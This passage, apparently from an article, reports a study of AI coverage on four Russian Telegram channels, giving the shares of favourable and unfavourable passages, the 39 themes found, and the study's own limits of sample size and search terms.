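The software labelled between 82% and 90% of the posts neutral, but the human readers found many more passages that favoured AI than the software did. News of a medical discovery can be neutral in tone and still make AI look useful. Favourable passages outnumbered unfavourable ones on every channel: 47% to 10.5% on Топор Live, 35% to 8.9% on Прямой Эфир Новости, 40.6% to 20% on РИА Новости and 7.9% to 5% on Mash. The posts most often presented AI as a helper. The negative passages dealt with fake information,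 fraud, lost jobs and AI getting out of control.

The team also sorted the material into 39 themes. Fourteen covered politics, international cooperation and security, and only one covered public access to AI. On this evidence, Markov's view of AI as a tool that helps humanity was already familiar to millions of Telegram users. His worry about people who can't appeal against an algorithm's decision was not among the main negative themes.

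The samples are small, though, and the figures for Mash add up to only about 77%, even counting the passages the team excluded. The search phrase also missed posts that mentioned only "neural networks" or used the Russian abbreviation for AI, so the results may not hold for everything these channels published about AI.
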